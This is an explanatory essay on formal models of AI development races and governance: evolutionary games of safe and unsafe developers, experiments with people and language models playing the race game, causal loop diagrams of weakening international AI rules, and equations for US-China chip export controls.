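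The model leaves out the politics of the talks. It has only two nations, whereas the main division in Geneva was between the many countries that wanted binding rules and a few large arms producers that did not. The simulated nations adopt the cap whenever the modeller switches it on, but a single government can block a real cap because the convention decides by consensus.

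## Safe and unsafe developers in a simulated AI race

Unlike the nations in Wilmes's simulation, real developers can accept a safety rule and then ignore it. Whether they do depends partly on how their competitors behave. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to explain how animal behaviour spreads, can model such choices. It follows a population in which each member uses a simple strategy, earns a payoff from interacting with others, and occasionally copies someone who earns more.

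The usual copying rule is a matter of probability. If A earns f_A and compares itself with B, who earns f_B, then A copies B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. With β = 0.1, A copies B half the time if they earn the same, and 88% of the time if B earns 20 more. Members also switch strategy at random occasionally, so a strategy that has died out can return.

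Copying creates a reinforcing loop. As more developers adopt a profitable strategy, the others see more examples of its success, and more of them adopt it. In system dynamics terms, the developers using a strategy are the only stock, and switching between strategies is the flow. Arms accumulate in the models of Richardson and Wilmes, but here every race starts level and ends in a payoff. There are also no delays, and the usual result is the long-run share of time the population spends with each strategy, which doesn't show when changes happen.

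### The race and its parameters

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) used this approach to model a race to dominate a field of AI. Two developers, drawn from a population of 100, compete to finish a fixed number of development steps. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE (follow safety precautions) or UNSAFE (ignore them). An unsafe developer saves the cost of the precautions and moves faster.

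| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the short race |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to finish | 100 |
| s | Steps per round when unsafe (1 when safe) | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, split if there is a tie | 10,000 |
| b | Income per round, which the two share in proportion to speed | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| p_r | Probability that a developer who is always unsafe suffers a disaster and loses everything it earned | varied |
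| p_fo | Probability per round that someone detects unsafe work, which costs the developer that round's income | 0.5 |

The population contains three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then repeats the rival's previous move. A developer who is always unsafe runs the full risk p_r, and one who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

Payoffs are averages per round. The prize is worth 100 a round to a safe developer who wins alone, and 150 to an unsafe one, who finishes in two thirds of the time. Leaving detection aside, the parameters give these earnings:

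| Risk of disaster (p_r) | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.0 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51.0 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 70% | 51.0 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 51.0 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

Detection makes little difference because it takes away at most 2.4 in a round from the 152.4 an unsafe developer stands to earn against a safe rival, before accounting for the risk of disaster. In a short race, an inspector who can take away only interim income will not deter anyone. To deter unsafe developers, the penalty has to put at risk either the prize or the speed they need to win it.

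### Two thresholds of risk

When the prize is large, b and c hardly affect the payoffs. In units of B/W, two safe developers earn 1/2 each. A safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one, who earns (1 − p_r)s. Two unsafe developers earn (1 − p_r)s/2 each.

Developers as a group do better with safety if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. In a large population, the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more when half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. Adding up each strategy's earnings against the two kinds of rival, safety spreads if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), or

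p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 1/3 and 7/9, or about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and earns developers more. Above 78%, in the compliance zone, safe development earns them more and spreads by itself. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe.

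The row for 60% shows how this happens. When nearly everyone is safe, an unsafe developer earns 10 more than its neighbours. That advantage grows to 30 by the time nearly everyone is unsafe, while average earnings fall from 51 to 31.

The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%, a developer does better to be unsafe whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, a developer who faces a safe rival does better to stay safe, so the game is a stag hunt, and reassurance could help. The title of a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is true in this model when the risk is below 33% or above 67%.

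Conditional safety does not protect the group, although similar strategies do well in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. A conditionally safe developer loses half a step to an unsafe rival in the first round. They then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the whole prize. But in a race of a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 a round and the lost half step matters little. Safe and conditionally safe developers then take over even at a risk of 60%.

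Han and colleagues found that in the short race, the dilemma zone grows with the number of developers until the compliance zone disappears. Extending the second calculation to N developers gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)). With s = 1.5, the threshold is 88% for three developers and 94% for five. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive all the safe developers of the prize.

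### When a safety rule lowers welfare

If the risk of disaster is 20%, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, and a rule that makes both safe cuts this to 51. In the compliance zone, the same rule changes nothing. Han and colleagues therefore argue that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone, and that a regulator needs to know both the risk and the length of the race before regulating. In some long races, they find that developers are too cautious and that encouraging them to take risks would raise welfare. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that one rule for all AI races would serve society badly, and that the races due to end soonest most need regulating.

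This conclusion depends on how the model measures welfare. Because payoffs are averages per round, a prize won in two thirds of the time counts 1.5 times as much. If the model instead added up earnings over a whole race, speed would have no value in itself and the innovation zone would nearly disappear. With the parameters above, the group would then do better with safety at any risk above about 1%, while copying would still favour unsafe development up to a risk of about 66%.

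Welfare here also means the developers' average earnings. The thresholds were the same when the racers shared the cost of a setback, but AI accidents can harm people who are not in the race. If a disaster costs outsiders d times the prize, the lower threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + d). When d is 9, it falls from 33% to about 3%, while the upper threshold stays at 78% because developers do not bear the outsiders' loss. The case against uniform rules is therefore reasonable for a race to build better advertising software, where failure mostly hurts the company that fails, but weak for systems whose failure could hurt millions of people.

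### Penalties, rewards and commitments

A year after the first version of the model, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added two ways for safe developers to counter unsafe ones. In one version, a safe developer can punish a rival for an unsafe move by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. In the other, it can reward a safe partner by speeding it up, for instance by lending staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

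Punishment works surprisingly well in the dilemma zone, even when it is inefficient. If punishing slows the punisher as much as its target, and by enough to stop them both, safe development prevails throughout the zone. The punisher gains nothing from such a race because neither side finishes. Punishers still prosper because they do well against other safe developers, while unsafe developers no longer have easy opponents. However, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, where unsafe development is better for the group.

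Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to sustain. Let s_α be the speed that the giver sacrifices and s_β the speed that the receiver gains. Rewarders then beat unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, a developer who gives up 0.5 of its own speed to add 1.0 to a partner's lowers the threshold from 78% to 67%. But safe developers who accept rewards without giving any always earn more than the rewarders. The population can therefore cycle, with rewarders displacing unsafe developers, plain safe developers displacing the rewarders, and unsafe developers then returning. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. However, the incentives in their model come from competitors, who slow themselves down by providing them, whereas a government can fine companies without falling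 behind in the race.

The same group later studied voluntary commitments. Before the race, developers can agree to be safe or decline, and only those who break a promise face a sanction. This produced good outcomes in all three zones of the short race. When the risk is low, developers decline to commit and can take the risk without being punished. In the dilemma zone, the sanction makes promises credible enough that both sides keep them. Again, these outcomes are good only if the developers' own earnings are the right measure. If outsiders bear the harm, developers will decline to commit in some races where society needs them to.

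### People in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the model's assumptions on people. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies; 340 completed the experiment. A safe choice advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round used the model's payoffs: 1 each if both companies were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe company and 0.6 for the safe one if they differed. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

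The company that had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Only winners risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither. Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added after seeing that people did not behave as the model predicted. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had participants choose one of six gambles before the race, but their choice did not predict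 how often they were unsafe.

The payoffs suggest a reason why the maximum risk mattered so little. These are the expected earnings in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A developer can beat a safe rival with a single unsafe move. Because the risk grows with the number of unsafe moves, making just one is worthwhile even at a risk level of 90%. In the original model, most developers are either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so this strategy rarely arises.

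The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis done after the registered predictions had failed. The analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just been unsafe. When both players had just been safe, those odds rose by about a third for each step the player was behind.

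This second effect is fragile: its p-value is 0.048, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. The same regression also implies that being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play after a player's own unsafe move. The evidence that players respond to the rival's last move is stronger, though not conclusive. In the registered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly fails to reach statistical significance.

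Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules alone could produce it. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so an unsafe move by a player who is behind carries no penalty if that player still loses. Real companies that take risks to catch up can cause accidents even if they don't win. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would take without competition.

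To explain the data, the researchers built an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The model fits best when earnings have little influence on which strategies players copy (β = 0.01) and random switching is common. With so much noise, such a model predicts a fairly even mix of safe and unsafe choices whatever the payoffs are, so the good fit is weak support for the theory.

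### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. They found that the evolutionary model, with strong copying, predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People's choices differ greatly from these predictions, and the language models differed greatly from one another. The table shows how often each language model chose unsafely in the first five rounds. The last column gives the share of a statistical model's predictive weight that came from the rival's previous move.

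| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

A third Gemini model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the last two in how often it was unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly while responding little to its rival, so a similar average does not mean similar behaviour. People were also far more varied. When Pham and colleagues grouped all the races by their sequence of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups, while Claude Opus 5 appeared in only two.

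Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Because it played against a copy of itself, its rival's moves also reflected the level of risk, so the 43% in the table is not evidence that it was reacting to them. Under the payoffs above, two players who always make the same choice earn slightly more by being unsafe at 10% risk and much more by being safe at 90%. A pair of identical AI agents might therefore avoid a dilemma that traps two people, but this is weak evidence of how either would treat a different rival.

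Pham and colleagues also tested whether larger groups are less safe, as the 2019 model predicts. They had two of the language models play in races of three, four and five players, and found no steady trend. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and the payoffs changed with group size.

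The wording of the prompt affected play more than anything in the game. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the task, because Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly only for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but most of the models compared were also small versions. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers in simulated races without first checking that they can follow the game.

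### Firms that calculate instead of copying

Economists usually assume that firms foresee how their rivals will act and choose the best response. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies this assumption to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it, whereas Han's developers mostly risk their own earnings.

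More rivals again make the race more dangerous. When more firms share a fixed total of industry resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner but has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 1,000. Winning is then worth 88 − 120 = −32 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm expects to lose 120 if a rival builds it, so once the others are racing, winning is the less bad outcome.

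The effect of limiting resources also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend part of the increase on safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms, although it would still delay AGI. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

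The two approaches give different results for restraint by a single firm. In the short evolutionary race, a lone safe developer loses for certain, and its rivals have a strong incentive to exploit it. In the economists' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads the others to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This happens because speed only improves the odds of winning, and a rival under less pressure has its own reasons to spend more on safety. A cautious public AI project can have the same effect. Whether a government should encourage one company to slow down first therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is. Both models assume an answer to that question, so neither can be used to determine it.

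### If the winner does not take everything

In Han's short race, the loser gets none of the prize. Critics object that real AI markets may support several companies at once, and that a country which comes second does not come away with nothing. The objection is important because the dilemma zone depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the loser receives a share λ of the prize when the race ends and keeps it even if the winner suffers a disaster. Repeating the earlier calculation, safety spreads when

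p_r > 1 − (1 + 2λs)/(s(3 − 2λ)).

The lower threshold stays at 33% for s = 1.5, because sharing does not change what two developers earn when they make the same choice. The upper one falls quickly:

| Loser's share of the prize | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% to 78% |
| 10% | 33% to 69% |
| 25% | 33% to 53% |
| 40% | none |

At 40%, the prize is split 1.5 to 1, in proportion to speed, and the dilemma disappears. A race with a generous second prize therefore needs much less regulation. A treaty could create such a prize by requiring the leader to share its gains, and this sharing might be easier to verify than safe conduct inside a laboratory.

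Developers can behave as if a race is winner-takes-all even when it isn't. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, invokes the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that a belief can become real through its consequences. A company that expects the loser to get nothing will cut corners even if the market would have supported both companies, so telling it that second place is worth something will help only if it believes this.

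Sharing the prize also does nothing for people outside the race. If a disaster does them harm worth nine times the prize, society prefers safety at any risk of disaster above about 3%. With a 40% share for the loser, unsafe development would still spread at risks of up to 33%.

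## National rivalry and weakening international rules

In the models described so far, rules are set from outside the model. Wilmes introduces a cap, and Han and colleagues give developers a sanction that always works. Real governments have to agree on their rules, and the rivalry that makes rules desirable may also make agreement harder. Two recent models try to capture this by treating the state of the international order as a variable. One is a causal loop diagram from an Indian think tank, and the other is a set of equations for the dispute between the United States and China over advanced chips.

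### One cause behind two loops

Reddy (2026) set out the diagram in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, a short essay for the Takshashila Institution. He wanted to explain why governments that turned from AI safety to industrial policy find it hard to turn back, despite public demand for restraint. He puts "creative insecurity" at the centre, using Mark Taylor's term for outside threats that push rival groups within a country to unite and pay for science and technology.

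Insecurity drives a domestic race. It leads a government to adopt an industrial policy for AI, which attracts investment, which raises capability. Greater capability then increases insecurity, because the other side is doing the same thing. Every link in the loop is positive, so the loop is reinforcing.

The last arrow omits the rival's response, which is the only way a country's own data centres can make it feel less secure. Until the rival responds, they may even make the country feel more secure. Suppose two equal states add capability in proportion to their insecurity, and each state's insecurity is its rival's capability minus m times its own. Both states then keep adding capability only if m is less than 1, meaning that a new data centre abroad alarms a government more than an equal one at home reassures it. Reddy's plus sign relies on m being less than 1.

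Insecurity also drives the loop that Reddy calls the Sinking Floor, in which international rules weaken. His account implies these signs:

| Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|
| Insecurity → willingness to accept binding rules | minus |
| Willingness → strength of agreements | plus |
| Strength of agreements → credibility of the rules | plus |
| Credibility → assurance about what rivals are doing | plus |
| Assurance → insecurity | minus |

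This loop is also reinforcing because it has an even number of negative links. More insecurity leads to weaker rules, which lead to more insecurity. The wording of the variables doesn't change this. Reddy writes of states being unwilling to be bound, which makes the first link positive and the second negative, but the loop still has two negative links.

The loop can also produce a recovery with the same five signs. If insecurity falls a little, states become more willing to commit, their agreements grow stronger and more credible, and the resulting assurance reduces insecurity further. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in either direction, so the diagram alone does not imply that rules must weaken.

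How far a change goes depends on the strength of the arrows. Suppose an outside event raises insecurity, and every arrow passes on 90% of any change. The rules loop has five arrows, so it returns 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the rise to insecurity, then 59% of that, and so on. The race loop has four arrows and returns 66%. Insecurity belongs to both loops, so when both operate, they return a total of 125% of the rise.

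| Share that each arrow passes on | Eventual rise, race loop only | Eventual rise, rules loop only | Eventual rise, both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 15 | 38 |
| 90% | 29 | 24 | no limit |

In the second row, each loop would fade on its own, but together they produce runaway growth. Removing any one arrow from the rules loop would stop the runaway growth, although the race would continue and insecurity would still end up 29 units higher. Nobody has measured the real shares, but the example shows why it matters whether every arrow in Reddy's diagram is real, since one missing arrow stops a loop completely.

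The diagram also omits an arrow from agreements to investment. In Reddy's account, agreements work only by reassuring governments. But a treaty that capped computing power would also restrain investment directly, and the lower capability that resulted would reduce insecurity. This path also has two minus signs, so it would strengthen the loop whether rules were getting stronger or weaker. Reddy may therefore understate what strong rules could achieve once they exist.

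A balancing loop opposes the two reinforcing loops. In it, visible harm leads to public demand and then to regulation, after a long delay. Reddy adds that lobbying grows with investment and weakens regulation. Weaker regulation leaves investment freer to grow, so these links form another reinforcing loop, with one plus sign (investment to lobbying) and two minus signs (lobbying to regulation, and regulation to investment).

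Reddy names two levers, better monitoring and an event that shocks governments into acting sooner. Both would speed up domestic regulation, but neither would directly reverse the loop that weakens international rules, unless the monitoring also gave states the missing assurance by letting them check on one another.

### The summit record

Reddy's evidence for the rules loop is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Their names suggest a change of priorities, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series, and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the fourth. The table lists who endorsed each main declaration and the Paris Call, a separate initiative by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

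| Declaration | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries | no | yes |
| Delhi, February 2026 | more than 80 countries | yes | yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | no | no |

Reddy describes a descent towards "broader declarations, thinner commitments", with "the two most capable states walking away in Paris". The latter claim is wrong, because the two governments that declined to sign in February 2025 were the United States and the United Kingdom, while China signed. The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, so the table shows governments joining some declarations and not others, with no steady withdrawal.

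The error matters for the first arrow, from insecurity to unwillingness. The American refusal fits this arrow well, since Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The British refusal does not fit, because the British government objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which is a complaint that the rules were too thin. China faces the same rivalry as the United States, yet it signed. However, none of these declarations was binding, so whether a state signed is weak evidence of whether it would accept binding rules.

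Insecurity can also make states more willing to commit to allies. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. Reddy's first arrow therefore needs two versions, one with a minus sign for rules shared with a rival and one probably with a plus sign for rules shared with allies against a rival.

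The claim that commitments weakened is better supported. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. This resembles the eroding goals archetype, although the decline began only after Seoul. Sixteen companies, including one from China, went further there than anyone had at Bletchley by promising to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits.

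The Paris Call has fewer signatories but more specific promises. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) links it to Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Its stated aim is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), so even this group treats safety partly as a means to wider use.

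Reddy's "strength" therefore combines two separate matters, how broad an agreement is and how demanding it is. Eighty countries that promise little could receive the same score as six that promise somewhat more. The group of eighty includes both leading powers, unlike the group of six, but only the six have agreed to anything an outsider could check.

The evidence for the diagram's arrow from weak agreements to lost credibility is mostly criticism. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth. But weak rules also create pressure for stronger ones, a balancing loop that the diagram omits. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, but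 it wants to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The balancing loop may be slow or weak, because calls for stronger rules don't always produce them.

The last two arrows, from credibility to assurance and from assurance to security, remain untested. No international AI agreement has included inspections that would let one government find out what another is building, so states have had no such assurance to lose. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing would probably look much the same if the summits had not taken place. The summit record is therefore consistent with governments failing to establish a minimum standard, but it does not show that an existing standard has weakened.

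### When a lead feeds itself

Reddy's race loop assumes that governments fear falling behind. Whether that fear is justified depends on whether a lead in AI lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines this question by modelling two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any work that people can do. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and the hardware to run AI. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which generates experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Imitation and slow investment counteract these effects.

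A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's terms, is a situation in which these feedbacks widen the gap until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. A reduced version with only two gaps shows how this can happen. Let T be the gap in technology and D the gap in deployment:

dT/dt = αD − δT

dD/dt = βT − γD

Here α and β measure how strongly each gap widens the other, and δ and γ measure how quickly each would close by itself. These are Richardson's equations without the grievance terms, applied to two features of one contest instead of two countries' arms. The gaps close if δγ is greater than αβ and widen if it is smaller. If each gap would close by itself at 20% a year (δ = γ = 0.2), two equal gaps halve in about 14 years when α = β = 0.15 and double in about 14 years when α = β = 0.25.

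So a lead can become permanent even though knowledge spreads and neither gap would grow alone. Sytsma likewise found in the full model that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is sufficient but not necessary for decisive advantage. In the reduced equations, an explosion corresponds to a negative δ, because the technology gap then widens itself faster than imitation narrows it. Both gaps then grow whatever the values of α, β and γ, as long as none is negative. This helps explain the report's finding that the follower can delay or avoid an advantage built on deployment and investment, but can do little about an intelligence explosion once it is under way.

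Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of parameters from wide ranges. Some produced convergence and others extreme dominance, for which the report uses a threshold of a hundredfold gap in income. The simulations do not establish which group the real world belongs to. They also assume that AI works reliably and causes no disasters, so the benefit of winning is as large as it could be.

Sytsma's model provides evidence for only some of the links in Reddy's loop. It supports the step from investment to capability and identifies conditions in which a rival's progress really is dangerous. It doesn't test whether fear drives investment, because savings rates are set outside the model and don't respond to fear. It also suggests an ending that Reddy's diagram lacks, in which a lead reinforces itself for so long that the follower can no longer compete and the other side wins the race.

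Sytsma found that a follower gains far more from acting while the gap is small than from acting later. A government that does not know whether leads last therefore has a reason to hurry, which intensifies the race, but also a reason to seek a treaty early, while it still has something to offer the leader in return.

### Export controls as three equations

Slowing a rival down is another response to insecurity, and the United States has tried it. In October 2022 it cut China off from the most advanced chips for AI and from the equipment to make them, and it widened the controls in 2023 and 2024. A model published in 2025 describes the dispute with three equations. The first is for X, the intensity of US export controls:

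dX/dt = a(Z) − b(Y)

The second is for Y, China's investment in its own technology:

dY/dt = c(X) − dY²

The third is for Z, the state of the global technology regime, which rises as the world moves towards two separate systems of chips, software and standards:

dZ/dt = e(X, Y)

The coefficient d of Y² is a constant. The terms a, b, c and e are functions, and the formulation describes their roles but does not give their formulas.

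Stronger controls raise Chinese investment through c, and Chinese investment reduces controls through b. Because only one of these effects is negative, they form a balancing loop. Investment also slows its own growth because its costs rise with the square of its level (Y), so doubling investment quadruples this effect. Controls and investment together move the regime towards a split through e, and the split affects controls through a. The sign of this last effect is unclear because a is described only as a term that "adjusts" the controls as the split approaches.

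The model's description presents the function b as the way Chinese investment reduces the *effectiveness* of controls, but in the equation b reduces their *intensity*. Controls don't necessarily become less intense when they become less effective. A chip ban can stay in force for years after Chinese factories have made it pointless, and a government that sees its ban failing may well tighten it.

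A simple choice of functions shows how much depends on this. Hold a at 1, let b(Y) = Y and c(X) = X, and set d to 1. The equations become

dX/dt = 1 − Y

dY/dt = X − Y²

and they rest at X = Y = 1. After a small disturbance, both variables return there. Now suppose that Washington tightens when China invests more, so that dX/dt = Y − 1. The resting point is the same, but it has become unstable, and a small disturbance ends up doubling about every 20 months. Depending on the direction of the first push, controls tighten without limit or disappear. The published equations fit both stories until someone specifies b.

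The choice of a matters just as much. As the two systems separate, Washington might tighten controls further because it has less trade left to lose. Tighter controls would then drive the systems further apart, creating a reinforcing loop. Or Washington might relax controls to keep Chinese customers for American companies, which would make the loop balancing.

The function e depends on X and Y but not on Z, so nothing slows the split as it nears completion or repairs it when tension eases. If controls and investment always push towards a split, Z can only rise. In the published simulation, the regime moves gradually towards a split, controls fluctuate, and Chinese investment grows quickly and then levels off because of the squared term. We learn little from the split or the levelling off if the equations allow few other outcomes.

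### Governments that learn by trial

The 2025 model adds a learning rule, so that the two governments can change their strategies. The rule is Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning. Each government keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much an action *a* is worth in a situation *s*. After acting, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and revises its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

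The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The term with "max" is the value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose Washington values tightening at 10. It tightens and gets a reward of 4, and the best action in the new situation is worth 20. With γ = 0.9, the experience was worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 22, to 11.2.

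This makes the governments more realistic than Richardson's, which never change how they react, but it adds choices that can decide the result. The rewards represent economic penalties and gains in technological leadership, and the modeler has to put a number on each. Washington will learn to tighten if the value placed on leadership is high, and to relax if the penalty for lost sales is high. Both the differential equations and the learning rule change X and Y, so the result also depends on how the simulation combines them.

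Another difficulty is that Q-learning usually needs many trials to find a good strategy, and each government would be learning while the other changed its behaviour. The United States has made only a handful of major changes to its chip controls since 2022, so a strategy that emerges after hundreds of simulated rounds may have little to do with decisions that officials make four or five times.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

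The best-supported part of the model is c, the effect of controls on Chinese investment. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, American controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace, partly by uniting groups that had been less committed to doing without American technology. This resembles Taylor's creative insecurity. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) also argues that controls often strengthen China's self-reliance. The AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Its V4 model, released in April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, according to Zhang's (2026) commentary for the University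 of Technology Sydney.

The controls could be working even if China invests more, because a country can spend more and still get fewer chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire* quotes a defender of the policy who argues that, even with smuggling, the controls impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI development. The controls are meant to limit what China's investment produces. The model cannot show whether they do, because Y measures effort and no variable measures results.

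The record for b is mixed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US eased its rule on exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Zhang suggests that President Trump may see advanced chips as something to bargain with, especially as China's own chips improve. The cost to American companies is another motive for relaxing the controls. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the domestic firms the policy was supposed to protect.

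Ten months later the United States tightened its rules. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to rent chips they could not import.

A single variable for the intensity of controls cannot represent both the January rule, which made it easier for China to buy chips, and the November rule, which made it harder to rent them. Averaged into one number, the two might cancel out, although they push Chinese companies in different directions. If renting becomes difficult while buying remains uncertain, making chips at home looks more attractive, which is the response that c describes. A more useful version of the model would give buying, renting and making chips each its own control and its own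 stock of computing power.

Besides investing, China imposes controls of its own. It adopted an export control law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American system, and since 2023 it has required licences for materials such as gallium, germanium and graphite, according to CSIS. In 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins that had moved to Singapore, Zhang notes. American controls that provoke Chinese controls, which provoke more American ones, form a reinforcing loop like Richardson's. The 2025 equations cannot represent this loop because they include controls for only one side.

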